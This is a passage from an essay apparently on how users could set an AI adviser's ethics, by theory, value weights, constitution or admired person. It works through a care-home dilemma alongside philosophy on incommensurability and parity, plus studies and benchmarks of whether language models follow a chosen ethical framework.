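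Whether values need a common unit depends on what the user chooses. Additive weights need one, and so does traditional utilitarianism, which adds up happiness. A constitution that ranks its rules doesn't, because the software only has to check which rule comes first and whether an option breaks it. An exemplar may or may not use a common unit. The woman's aunt may have had a rough exchange rate in mind, or only a sense of which option was better, and her niece could follow her advice either way.

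Options must also be ranked in some particular respect. Cheese is better than chalk for eating but worse for writing. "Best" could mean best for the woman's father, best for her own life or morally best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that duty and self-interest rest on separate basic principles and can conflict. The woman is weighing a promise against her own income, so an adviser that recommends "the best option" needs to tell her what it means by "best".

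### The small-improvement argument

Suppose the woman has visited the care home, talked to her employer and thought for weeks. She concludes that keeping her father at home is neither better nor worse than moving him to the care home. This seems to imply that the two options are equally good.

Then the care home offers him a better room, overlooking the garden, for the same fee. If the original offer and keeping him at home were equally good, the new offer must be better than both, and she should now move him. But she may well feel that the garden room doesn't settle the decision. If she is right, neither of the original options was better than the other, and they weren't equally good either.

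Several philosophers have used this argument. Joseph Raz's 1986 version compares a career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. Additive weights can't reproduce the pattern. With equal weights, home and the care home tie at 0.55, so if the garden room raises the care home's loyalty score by just 0.01, the care home wins.

*The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) argues against the reply that one option really is better, or they really are equal, and she can't tell which. Someone who has just tasted coffee and tea can judge that neither tastes better to them, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee. They don't seem to lack any information. Chang also imagines a committee that studies two philosophers' work thoroughly and concludes that neither shows more talent. Anyone who says the committee must be wrong has to explain why careful people keep making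 this mistake.

The coffee example is convincing about taste, but people have less authority over moral questions. The woman could be wrong about how strongly a promise binds. But an adviser that follows her ethics is closer to the coffee case, because its advice depends on what matters to her. She can be wrong about that too, but if she has the facts and still can't rank the options, there is little basis for designing the software to assume she has a hidden ranking.

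### Incomparable, on a par or vague?

Raz concluded that such options are incomparable, meaning that no comparison between them holds. On this view, reason doesn't settle which to choose, but Raz thought a person can still reasonably choose either.

Chang thinks the options are comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par". Applied to this case, her argument starts with a care home that is filthy and where nobody answers the bell. Keeping the father at home is clearly better than that, so the two options are comparable. The care home then improves in small steps until it matches the real one. It is hard to believe that one slightly cleaner corridor could make the options impossible to compare, so they must still be comparable at the end. But neither is better then, and they aren't equal, so some other relation must hold.

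In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang describes parity as a difference in value that has a size but makes neither option better. Options on a par are similar in overall value but good in very different ways.

Chang limits the step-by-step argument to cases where people balance one consideration against another. Suppose that under the woman's constitution, one option beats another only if it is better for her or her father and worse for neither. If one option scores 10 for her and 9 for him, and the other scores 9 for her and 10 for him, neither beats the other. One more point for her would make the second option better, so a small change can determine whether this rule ranks the options.

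Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument exploits vagueness, as in the puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap, but removing enough grains does. Chang replies that "comparable", unlike "heap", doesn't come in degrees. Elson thinks this defence fails.

Vagueness may explain the woman's difficulty without a fourth relation. In *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, Broome (1997) suggests comparing one option with a range of others. If her job paid £500,000 a year, many people would think she should keep it and hire the best care available. If it paid £500, she should obviously give it up. For some salaries in between, there is no definite answer, just as there is none to whether some men are bald. Broome attributes many such cases to indeterminacy in the weights, that is, in exactly how much one consideration counts against another.

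Broome argued that the whole middle zone must be vague. If it instead contained salaries at which neither option was better, with blurred edges around them, then at the upper edge keeping her father at home would definitely not be better, while keeping the job might be. Broome thought even this slight advantage would make keeping the job better, just as scales tip under the smallest extra weight, so the edge would not be blurred.

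This principle has exceptions. Elson prefers to spend holidays in large countries and otherwise doesn't care about size. France is borderline large and Ireland definitely isn't, so Ireland is definitely not the better destination. France might be better, but it isn't definitely better, because it might not count as large. In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), Broome accepts the counterexample but still argues that hard comparisons are vague. Elson defends the same view without relying on the principle in *Incommensurability as vagueness*.

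Chang's main objection is that if these choices were merely vague, a person could reasonably settle them however they liked, which wouldn't explain why they are hard. This objection seems too quick, since people can agonise over a vague boundary when a lot depends on it.

Vagueness is easy for a designer to build. The woman could set loyalty's weight to "somewhere from 0.4 to 0.6", and the adviser could call an option better only if it scores higher at every weight in that range. The care home scores higher at 0.4 and keeping her father at home scores higher at 0.6, so neither is better. That is still true if the garden room raises the care home's loyalty score from 0.3 to 0.35, which is the pattern that a single weight couldn't produce.

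The software has to compare the options weight by weight. If it stored only each option's lowest and highest totals, it would get 0.50 to 0.60 for the original care home and 0.53 to 0.62 for the one with the garden room. These ranges overlap, so they wouldn't show that the garden room was an improvement. Chang goes further, arguing in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that ranges of value can't represent parity at all. A designer who uses ranges is therefore closer to Broome's side.

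### When people refuse to trade

Some people wouldn't use the slider at all. They think their word comes first and that no salary could compensate for breaking it.

The philosopher James Griffin called the extreme form of this "trumping", where any amount of one value outranks any amount of another. Such strict priority is almost the opposite of having no ranking, because the same value always wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is even compatible with measuring both values. A milder form applies only past a threshold. For example, someone might break a small promise for money, but not a serious one.

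Other people object to the exchange itself. Raz imagines someone being offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would be indignant. Raz thinks this is because part of being a husband or wife is refusing to treat companionship and money as exchangeable, not because companionship is worth more than the money. The woman might feel the same about being a daughter.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term "taboo trade-off" for an exchange between a sacred value, such as life or honour, and an ordinary one, such as money. In an experiment that Tetlock and colleagues published in 2000, people read about a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to spend a million dollars on saving a boy's life. They thought worse of him if he deliberated at length than if he decided quickly, even when he saved the boy. When he had to choose which of two boys to save, which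 Tetlock calls a "tragic" trade-off, they thought better of him for taking his time.

An adviser that asked the woman what salary would make it worth breaking her promise could therefore offend her before it gave any advice. But her job also pays for her food and rent, so the adviser could instead ask how she might look after both her father and herself, which would be much less offensive. Tetlock found that people often accept a taboo trade-off once somebody presents it as a tragic one. Designers should be cautious about this, because wording that spares a user's feelings can also lead her to accept something she would otherwise reject. The finding also suggests that a refusal to trade isn't always a fixed part of a person's ethics.

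### Can a large weight imitate a strict rule?

A designer might try to represent strict priority by letting users give one value a very high weight. With loyalty at 0.99 and security at 0.01, keeping the father at home scores 0.893 and the care home scores 0.305, and no increase in the care home's security score could reverse that ranking.

The imitation fails for very small breaches. Suppose the father could spend one night in respite care so that his daughter can attend an interview for a secure job that she could do from home. This lowers the loyalty score from 0.9 to 0.895 and raises security from 0.2 to 0.8. The loss is about 0.005 and the gain is 0.006, so the adviser recommends the night away. A strict rule that he must never leave home would forbid it. (Many users would prefer the advice they got from the weight, which may mean they didn't want a strict rule.)

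It also fails for small risks. If a plan improves her security by 0.6 points but carries a 1-in-200 chance that her father will later have to move, the adviser multiplies the harm by that chance and recommends the plan. A strict rule against taking any such risk wouldn't help much, because almost every plan carries some chance of a broken promise. She would have to say how much risk is acceptable. And if the scores have no upper limit, as when software counts everyone who benefits, enough small gains will outweigh a harm of any finite weight.

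A strict rule is better stored as a filter that removes every option that breaks it before the software adds anything up. But a filter ignores how badly an option breaks the rule, and it leaves nothing to recommend when every option breaks a rule, as with the two constitutions the woman might set to adherence level 5.

### What weights can still do

People who say their values can't be weighed on one scale still act as if they could be, at least roughly. The woman has sometimes left her father with a neighbour to go to work, and nobody would call that a betrayal. Parents who would never put a price on a child's safety accept the small risk of driving their children to parties. People make these trade-offs even when they refuse to use numbers, but without numbers they may not notice how inconsistent their choices are.

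Weights can also summarise a person's choices without measuring worth, much as a line through scattered points summarises data. If a weight of about 0.6 on loyalty fits most of the woman's past decisions, it can help her with the next one even if loyalty has no units. Chang says models that assume a common unit are "at best" crude heuristics for rational choice. A crude heuristic may be good enough for deciding which weekends to visit, but it is less suited to choices as close as the one between home and the care home, where there is no clear pattern for the weights to summarise.

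Nor do the scores have to be added. Suppose the part-time compromise scores 0.55 for loyalty and 0.5 for security. With equal weights it gets 0.525, less than the 0.55 that the other two get, and with any other weights one of the others beats it by more. The additive rule never recommends it. But the woman may care most about not sacrificing either value, and multiplying the two scores captures this:

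- home: 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18
- care home: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24
- compromise: 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275

The compromise now wins. Multiplication doesn't need a common unit either, since doubling every loyalty score would leave the order of the options unchanged. But it needs a meaningful zero for each value, and it assumes that doubling one score makes up for halving the other. Other formulas could make the promise count for more if her father is unhappy in care, which would cover some of the cases where she says "it depends".

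### Dividing confidence among theories

A user torn between theories could choose several and give a percentage for her confidence in each. These percentages differ from value weights, because someone who is 60% confident in Kantianism thinks there is a 40% chance that it is wrong, while someone who weighs loyalty against security can be certain that both matter. Dividing confidence among theories still assumes theory-centrism, though it would suit the philosopher in Seakgwa's study who described their ethics as a mixture.

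The best-known way to combine the theories is to maximise "expected choiceworthiness", which William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). Each theory rates each option, and the software multiplies each rating by the user's confidence in the theory and adds up the results. Suppose the woman is 60% confident in a strict Kantianism that holds her to the promise unless her father releases her, and 40% confident in utilitarianism:

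| | Home | Care home | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian rating | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Utilitarian rating | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 6.0 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
| The same, with utilitarian ratings divided by ten | 6.0 | 0.28 | 2.8 |

The compromise scores highest with the original utilitarian ratings, but if they are all divided by ten, keeping her father at home scores highest. Within utilitarianism, that division changes nothing, just as measuring a room in centimetres instead of millimetres doesn't change its size. But neither theory includes a rate for converting utilitarian points into Kantian ones. A common unit is at least as doubtful for two theories as it was for two values. A Kantian may also judge an act only as right or wrong, without rating how wrong it is. And if an act is infinitely bad under one theory, even 1% confidence in that theory is enough to rule the act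 out.

For theories that do supply amounts, MacAskill and his co-authors propose rescaling each theory's ratings so that they all have the same spread. If the software does this using only the options on offer, it repeats the mistake that let a $200 price difference decide Monat's choice of car, because a theory that rates the options almost equally would count as much as one that rates them far apart. Rescaling across many kinds of decision reduces the problem.

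The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a different approach in 2009, a "moral parliament". Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the user's confidence in it, and the delegates bargain before they vote. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates act as if a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This gives even a group with 60% of the delegates a reason to make concessions. The delegates could also trade votes over time, giving way on decisions that matter little under their theory.

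Some bargaining rules avoid comparing stakes. One, from the mathematician John Nash, multiplies what each side gains over having no deal and picks the option with the largest product. If each side gets its worst option without a deal, the compromise wins, because keeping the father at home gives the utilitarians no gain and the care home gives the Kantians none. Dividing the utilitarian ratings by ten doesn't change the result. But somebody has to decide what happens without a deal, and the result depends on that decision.

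Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built a working example, the Moral Parliament Tool, for decisions about charitable giving. Users assign delegates to different worldviews and choose a rule for turning the delegates' views into a budget across projects. The rules include voting, bargaining and maximising expected choiceworthiness. A budget can give each worldview something because money is easy to divide, but many moral choices are all or nothing.

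The rule can matter as much as the delegates. With the same 60/40 split, following the woman's favourite theory means keeping her father at home, while bargaining leads to the compromise. A user unsure which theory to believe would also have to choose a rule, and she probably has even less idea how to do that.

### What to say when there is no ranking

An adviser that always names a best option will sometimes name one that the user's settings don't support. When the woman's settings don't decide the matter, the adviser should tell her why, because the right response depends on the cause. If the problem is a missing fact, such as how her father would cope with moving back and forth, she can arrange a trial week. If two of her rules conflict, she can amend one. If she has all the facts and still can't rank the options, more questions about her weights will probably tire her without helping.

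The adviser can still rule out some options. Andersson and Herlitz give the example of an apple, a pear and an orange, where the pear is better than the orange but the apple can't be ranked against either, so nobody should choose the orange. Similarly, if a second care home is more expensive and less pleasant than the first and no better in any other way, the adviser should rule out the second, even though it can't rank either one against keeping the father at home.

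Philosophers disagree about what justifies a choice among the options that remain. One common view is that an option is justified as long as no other is better. Chang replies that if the options are incomparable, being "not worse" doesn't recommend an option, and the person chooses without the guidance of reason. If the options are on a par, she thinks people can commit to one and so give themselves a new reason to choose it. The woman could decide to be a daughter who keeps her word, or one who stays able to support herself. It is puzzling how a decision could create a reason. But it seems better for her to ask which choice she is prepared to stand by than to let the software pick at random without telling her. The software can't make that commitment for her.

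The adviser can, however, keep a record of her choices. Suppose she turns down the garden room in January and keeps her father at home. In March the care home has only a darker room at the same price, and the adviser again can't rank moving him there against keeping him at home. If it only tells her that either choice is reasonable, her father could end up in a worse room than the one she refused, even though each choice looked fine when she made it. She may have good reasons to change her mind, but the adviser should remind her about the garden room first.

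## How finely each kind of choice states a person's view

The woman has to express her view in the settings before an adviser can tell her that those settings don't decide the matter. Some kinds of choice let her express much more of her view than others. Counting the possible settings is the easiest way to compare them, but the count can be misleading.

### Counting settings

A menu of four theories has four settings, or a few more if users can edit the principles, as in Genet. Ten sliders with five levels each have 5¹⁰ (9,765,625) settings. Under the additive rule, only the proportions between weights matter, so setting every slider to 2 gives the same advice as setting every slider to 4. If levels run from 1 to 5, removing such duplicates leaves 9,764,599 different sets of weights.

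Most of these differences don't affect the recommendation in any particular decision. Two sliders, for loyalty and security, can be set in 25 combinations. With the original scores, the adviser recommends keeping the father at home in the ten combinations where loyalty is higher and moving him to the care home in the ten where security is higher. The other five are ties.

A constitution has no such limit. Even in the 1,500 characters that ChatGPT's free plan allows for custom instructions, a user could write more different texts than anybody could list. But the advice then depends on how the model interprets the text, as it did with the woman's four lines.

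Naming a person is a single choice, like picking a theory, but it brings in that person's opinions on thousands of subjects. If the woman names her aunt, those opinions are all her aunt's, and the woman can't edit them.

### A simple view that sliders miss

More levels don't always help. The part-time compromise lost at every weight when it scored 0.55 for loyalty and 0.5 for security, and it still loses if it scores 0.54 for both. It is better than keeping the father at home on security (0.54 against 0.2) and better than the care home on loyalty (0.54 against 0.3), so neither rival beats it on both values. If *w* is the weight on loyalty, the weight on security is 1 − *w*, and the totals are:

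- home: 0.9*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*) = 0.2 + 0.7*w*
- care home: 0.3*w* + 0.8(1 − *w*) = 0.8 − 0.5*w*
- compromise: 0.54*w* + 0.54(1 − *w*) = 0.54

Home scores at least 0.55 when *w* is 0.5 or more, and the care home does when *w* is 0.5 or less. So the compromise never wins, however many levels the slider has.

Yet the wish to sacrifice neither value is simple, and a rule that compares only each option's lower score captures it. Those scores are 0.2 for home, 0.3 for the care home and 0.54 for the compromise.

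The additive rule ranks even a lottery above the compromise. A 40% chance of home and a 60% chance of the care home has an expected score of 0.54 for loyalty and 0.56 for security, which is slightly better than the compromise. But the lottery would leave the woman with either no job or a broken promise, and she wants the compromise because it avoids both.

*ParetoChat* (2026), which describes a language-model interface for decisions with several objectives, calls options like this "unsupported". Such options also occur in engineering. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) tried several scoring rules on a set of options with the same kind of shape. As the weights changed, the weighted sum's choice jumped from one extreme to the other, while some other rules could pick options in between.

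A small change in the scores would let the compromise win, but only for a narrow range of weights. If it scored 0.56 on both values, it would win when loyalty's weight is between 0.48 and about 0.51. On two five-level sliders, this happens only when she sets both to the same level. A designer could also add a third value, such as "avoiding a total sacrifice", and score the compromise highly on it, but the designer would have to anticipate her view.

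### Four views, four ways to state them

A better test than counting is to take some views that people plausibly hold and see which choices can state them. Here are four that the woman might have:

- **A rule with an exception.** She keeps her promises unless keeping one would cost her her only income.
- **A value that matters more at work than at home.** She is strictly honest at work, where she handles other people's money, but tells her father that she slept well when she didn't.
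- **Indecision between two outlooks.** Some days she thinks like a utilitarian and some days like a Kantian.
- **Admiration except on one subject.** She would follow her aunt on everything but paid work, which her aunt thinks a woman should give up for her family.

| View | Theory | Value weights | Constitution | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule with an exception | Only if the theory already has that exception | No; a lower weight weakens the rule in every case | Yes, in one sentence | Only if the person made the same exception |
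| More at work than at home | Only if the theory draws the same line | Yes, with separate weights for each | Yes | Only if the person lived that way |
| Torn between two outlooks | Yes, with a percentage for each theory | Partly, with a range for each weight | Yes, by asking for both answers | Yes, by naming two people |
| Admires someone except on one subject | No | No | Yes, but the adviser still needs to know about the person | Not with a name alone |

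Views like these aren't unusual. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about which of two patients should get a kidney. Half of them used thresholds or other rules that a plain weight can't capture. Some cared whether a patient had dependants but not how many. Others ignored time on the waiting list until it reached about five years, because they had heard that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Six people were unsure of their judgments, and four changed their minds during the interview. A designer can build a threshold into the scores, but each user would need a different one.

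The constitution does best in the table because a text can describe a theory, a set of weights or a person. Weights have the most trouble with the first view because adding up scores can't preserve a strict priority. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) also points out this limit.

For the second view, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests giving an assistant different weights for different contexts and letting the user switch between them by choosing a "mode". The designer could also change the list of values. *What values should an agent align with?* describes Axies, a method for finding the values that matter in one context, such as safety and efficiency in driving. Users could understand the resulting values, though some values within a context were similar.

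Modes should work well for the woman's white lies. They are less useful in the care-home case, which involves both her job and her father. She would have to choose between "work" and "home" before the adviser could help her, and she might choose whichever gave the answer she wanted.

A user who sets loyalty and security both at 0.5 has stated a definite view, that they count equally, which is different from being undecided. Being undecided also doesn't mean that she would be happy to toss a coin. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) reports a small study in which coin-tossing was a poor explanation of people's indecision, and points out that people can be undecided because the options are too similar or because they don't feel qualified to choose. Percentages for two theories come closer to expressing indecision, but they may have to vary. *Accounting for Context* (2026) argues that an agent should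 adjust its confidence in ethical theories to the circumstances. For example, if it lacks the computing power to estimate consequences accurately, that should affect how much weight it gives utilitarianism.

A user who is undecided should probably say so in words and tell the adviser how to handle that. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found that language models asked to allocate a kidney typically chose one patient with little sign of indecision, so the user can't count on an adviser to detect that they are undecided.

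The exception for her aunt is the hardest to carry out. The instruction "Follow my aunt, except about paid work" is clear, but her aunt may have nursed her parents at home because she thought a job should come second. Removing that opinion would then also remove the aunt's reason for the decision that the woman most admires. The same problem arises with famous people. Many admirers of Aristotle would like to leave out his defence of slavery. He based it partly on the claim that some people lack the ability to deliberate, and he used a related claim to justify husbands' rule over their wives. An adviser told to drop "slavery" would have to decide whether to drop his defence of husbands' rule as well.

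### How many values a list needs

With sliders, users can't express a value that isn't on the list. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* introduces the Moral Dilemma Dataset, which gives some idea of how long the list might have to be. The dataset contains 1,618 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, along with 51,776 judgments from other users and their reasons. One person asks whether it is all right not to pay for a brother's graduate school, when they could afford to but have two children.

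The researchers used software to extract 3,783 different expressions of value from reasons written by people and by language models. They then grouped these into 60 values, such as autonomy, compassion and child welfare.

The ten most-cited values made up only 35.2% of mentions, so a page with sliders for those ten would leave out almost two-thirds of what people appealed to. This probably overstates the problem for one user, because the figure pools many people, each of whom may care about only a few of the 60 values. The number 60 also depends partly on judgment. Automatic grouping produced 73 heavily overlapping clusters, which the researchers merged and tidied with help from a language model and five human annotators. The final list still has separate entries for "care" and "compassion", which most people would struggle to weigh against each other. The forum's users write in English and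 are comfortable describing their family quarrels to strangers, so other groups might cite different values.

Language models drew on fewer values. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of mentions, and autonomy alone accounted for 22.3%, compared with 5.5% for people. These were older models, but if the same is true of an adviser, a user who forgets to mention a value can't assume that the software will supply it.

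Some evidence suggests that a long list works better than a short one. The researchers gave models profiles of the values that people tend to cite on each topic, then compared how often models and people judged the same behaviour acceptable. With profiles based on the 60 values, the average gap was 8 percentage points. The best method without profiles, which pooled the answers of several models, left a gap of 22 points, and profiles based on six moral foundations did no better than that method. But the test was whether models could reproduce the range of opinion in a crowd, so a list that was too coarse for this test might still be fine for one person who cares mostly about loyalty and security.

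### Values cards

A single word can also be too coarse to express a person's value, however long the list of words is. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose replacing such words with "values cards". They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to in a certain kind of choice, as long as these matter to her for more than practical reasons. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open, which is only a practical concern, and that it is intimate enough for a real conversation, which reflects a value.

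Each card has a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. Klingefjord and colleagues show that "honesty" can become three different cards:

- **Epistemic Humility** is about the strength of one's evidence and the limits of one's knowledge.
- **Honest Exchange** is about how the other person could misunderstand, and about inviting their view.
- **Embodied Authenticity** is about whether one's words feel true to oneself, even when they are hard to say.

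The woman might be honest in all three senses, yet each could lead to a different conversation with her father. To be authentic, she might tell him outright that she can't go on, while for the sake of honest exchange she might look for a way to say it without making him sound like a burden.

A GPT-4 chatbot produced the cards by interviewing 500 Americans about what ChatGPT should consider when it answers a difficult question. One of the three questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and another from the parent of a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. If people answered with a slogan, the chatbot could ask about choices they had made or somebody they admired. They could edit their card until they were satisfied with it, and 97% ended up with one. They also compared values within particular contexts, such as advising someone in distress, by judging whether a person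 in a story had become wiser by moving from one value to another.

Klingefjord and colleagues wanted a common guide for training models, but a user could keep her own set of cards. The woman might have one for times when her father is frightened or ill, which lists whether he understands what is happening, what he can still decide for himself, and whether somebody he loves is with him. An adviser could infer from that card that a care home with open visiting hours serves much of what she means by loyalty, which it couldn't infer from a weight of 0.6.

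A card is a short piece of a constitution, with a fixed layout that makes its author be specific. But a model still has to interpret the words, and cards don't include rules for resolving conflicts between them. To resolve those, the author would also have to compare cards herself, without the votes of 499 other people.

The link to context may also matter less than it seems. When participants picked values that would be wise to apply to their question, they chose cards written for other questions (38.3% of the time) about as often as cards written for their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues welcome this result because it suggests that cards carry over to new situations. But if a card about abortion advice suits a question about homework equally well, it may be less specific than it looks.

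### Should a selection fix reasons or verdicts?

Two people can agree on a verdict for different reasons. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed counted a patient's past drinking or smoking against him because he might not look after a new kidney. Others did so because they held him responsible for his illness. The two groups would agree about many patients but could easily disagree about one who gave up drinking ten years ago.

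A user can specify either the verdicts an adviser should reach or the reasons it should use. The line "never put my father in a care home" specifies a verdict, which the adviser can follow without being given a reason. A values card specifies reasons and leaves the verdict open. Verdicts are easier to check, but they give little guidance in cases the user didn't foresee.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested which one people want from an adviser. They gave 121 people in the US and UK a standard questionnaire on the Schwartz values and used the results to build three AI advisers for each person. Participants then read eight dilemmas, along with all three advisers' replies to each one.

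In one dilemma, the user's best friend, Maya, has her 30th birthday party just before an important work presentation. Suppose a participant's questionnaire ranks benevolence above achievement, which favours going to the party. The three advisers then reply as follows:

- **Same decision, same reasons.** Go, because Maya has always been there for you.
- **Same decision, other reasons.** Go, because handling both commitments will strengthen your reputation.
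- **Other decision, same reasons.** Stay at home, because you are too burned out to be a warm friend tonight.

Participants said which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. They chose the one that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision 40% of the time, the one that shared both their reasons and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time.

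The two advisers that recommended the same decision differed only in their reasons, and the gap between them was not statistically significant, so the result doesn't show that people simply want an adviser with their reasons. People may not have noticed the difference in reasons. In an earlier check, other readers compared pairs of replies that recommended the same option and rated how different their reasons were at an average of only 3.02 out of 5.

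Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative that appeals to what they already care about. A less flattering explanation may be that many people enjoy hearing that a self-interested choice is a caring one, for example that skipping a party is an act of friendship. Caring for others ranked above success and status for 88% of the participants, so in half of the dilemmas the favourite adviser was usually giving them a caring reason to do the more self-interested thing, such as taking the better-paid job or charging a friend for a performance. The preference for that adviser seems to have been stronger in those dilemmas. The woman might like to hear that moving her father would make her a better daughter. That might be true, but she would have reason to be suspicious of how much she liked hearing it.

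Participants didn't set their own profiles, either. The "opposite" decision was the reverse of the one their questionnaire scores favoured, but they might not have made the favoured decision themselves. Someone who generally ranks friendship above success might still stay at home before a big presentation. So the result may be partly due to profiles that were too coarse to predict what people would do.

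The study also left out conflicts like the woman's, because Park and colleagues needed values that pull in clearly different directions. Most of the 200 dilemmas they started with set neighbouring values against each other, most commonly benevolence against security (42 dilemmas).

In the last part of the study, people considered using the same advisers for new tasks, without seeing what the advisers would say. People no longer preferred an adviser that shared their reasons but reached the opposite decision, and no adviser was a clear favourite. The share who refused to use any of them rose with the software's role, from 12% when they would only consult it to 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act for them. The choices were hypothetical. The 12% and 38% figures come from the same six situations, such as apologising to a friend or dividing $1,000 among charities, but the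 drafting tasks were different.

This makes sense if people care about reasons when thinking and about decisions when handing over control. An adviser that only talks could take the woman's values as given and make the best case for each of her three options. If it were to write to the care home on her behalf, she would want to settle at least some verdicts in advance, starting with "don't send anything until I have spoken to my father".

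### Effort and checking

Choosing a theory takes seconds. Setting sixty sliders would take ten minutes at ten seconds each, which leaves little time to think about each one. Comparing every pair of values takes 45 questions for ten values and 1,770 for sixty. The median participant in the values-card study needed 15 minutes to complete the process for one question. That much effort may be justified for a decision about a father's last years, but probably not for choosing which eggs to buy.

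People with the clearest priorities may be the least willing to make the effort. Park and colleagues divided participants into three groups by how strongly they ranked one value above the other in the dilemmas. The group with the weakest preferences refused an adviser's draft 16% of the time, compared with 41% for the group with the strongest. Perhaps people who know what they think see less need for an adviser.

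A fine setting is also harder to check. The woman could test an adviser on ten past two-option decisions that she is still sure about. Ten answers can form at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different patterns, so the test can't distinguish most of the nearly ten million slider settings. She would need at least 24 decisions, even perfectly chosen ones, to distinguish them all. A constitution is easier to check in one respect, because she can read each line and decide whether she agrees. But she can't see how a model will apply "serious harm" until she asks it. With a theory or a person, she can check the advice but has little to adjust if it is wrong.

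She would probably do best to start with a few rough settings and add detail only where it changes the advice. The advice she gets depends heavily on whether losing her job counts as serious harm, and hardly at all on whether loyalty is set at 0.6 or 0.7. After each addition, she can rerun the same ten decisions to see which answers have changed.

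## Do language models follow the user's selection?

Even if the woman states her view in full, the model behind the adviser may ignore her settings or change things she didn't ask it to change. What counts as following a selection depends on what she selected:

| Unit of choice | What following it means | In the care-home case |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Reasoning as the theory does, to a verdict the theory supports | A Kantian adviser asks whether her father would release her from the promise |
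| Value weights | Changing the advice by the amount set and leaving other values alone | Raising loyalty from 0.4 to 0.6 turns "care home" into "keep him at home" |
| Constitution | Obeying the text, including its exceptions | The adviser applies "serious harm" as she meant it |
| Person | Judging as that person would, even in situations they never faced | The adviser says what her aunt would tell her to do |

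A test also has to establish the model's output when the user has selected nothing. If an assistant recommends the part-time compromise to everybody, its advice will match the settings of a user who favours the compromise, even though it never used those settings.

### Reasoning under a named theory

The most detailed test of whether models follow a chosen theory is part of *MOREBENCH* (2025), a benchmark for moral reasoning. The test has 150 scenarios, 30 for each of five theories, and the model has to reason according to the named theory. Three are Kantianism, Bentham's utilitarianism and Aristotle's virtue ethics. In the other two, morality is a kind of agreement. T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. David Gauthier defines moral rules as those that self-interested people would accept because cooperation benefits them.

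The researchers recruited 53 people with training in moral philosophy, most of them with doctorates, to write the marking schemes. Each scheme lists criteria for what good reasoning under the theory should include or avoid, each weighted from −3 to +3. A language model then checks which criteria a response meets. It agreed with the human experts about as well as they agreed with each other. A response that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 100, and the reverse scores 0.

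The researchers tested 14 models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They scored both the final answers and the "thinking" that the models write before answering:

| Theory | Thinking, average | Final answer, average | Final answer, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantianism | 65.9 | 77.4 | 70.4 to 81.3 |
| Utilitarianism | 64.8 | 76.0 | 66.4 to 81.8 |
| Virtue ethics | 58.0 | 73.5 | 63.6 to 78.5 |
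| Scanlon's contractualism | 62.6 | 73.1 | 62.9 to 79.4 |
| Gauthier's contractarianism | 56.7 | 68.8 | 55.0 to 78.3 |

*MOREBENCH* focuses on the thinking scores and warns that people who customise a model's ethics may have more trouble with some theories than with others. The final answers, which users read, are less worrying. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 27.9 for its thinking on virtue ethics but 74.6 for its answers. Companies with closed models usually release only summaries of the thinking, so the thinking score may be low because the summary left things out.

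The choice of theory also matters more for some models than for others. GPT-5's answers scored between 76.2 and 81.3 on all five theories, while Claude Opus 4.1's scored 73.2 on Kantianism and 55.6 on Gauthier's theory. But the two Claude models wrote much shorter answers than the others, and a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. Each theory also has its own scenarios and marking schemes, so the criteria for Gauthier's theory may have been harder to meet.

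A high score doesn't show that the model reached the theory's verdict. For the main benchmark, which names no theory, the researchers wanted marking schemes that didn't favour either side of a dilemma. They had experts write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the two sets scored about the same (0.53 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect). That aim is sensible for a general test of moral reasoning, but if the theory schemes work the same way, a robot that served Mia another drink and one that refused could both score well as Kantians, provided they both discussed autonomy and using people as mere means.

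A model's reasoning seems to influence its answer. When researchers replaced three models' reasoning with an expert's argument for the other side, the models changed their decision in 81% to 92% of cases. When the expert's argument supported the original choice, they changed it in 1% to 10% of cases. So if software made a model reason like a utilitarian, its advice would probably change too.

### Training a model on a theory

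A company could also train a separate model for each option it offers users. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (June 2026), using four constitutions of ten articles each. Three set out consequentialism (the family of theories that includes utilitarianism), Kantian-style deontology and virtue ethics. The fourth describes a "subordinate" agent that serves humans and leaves all final aims to them.

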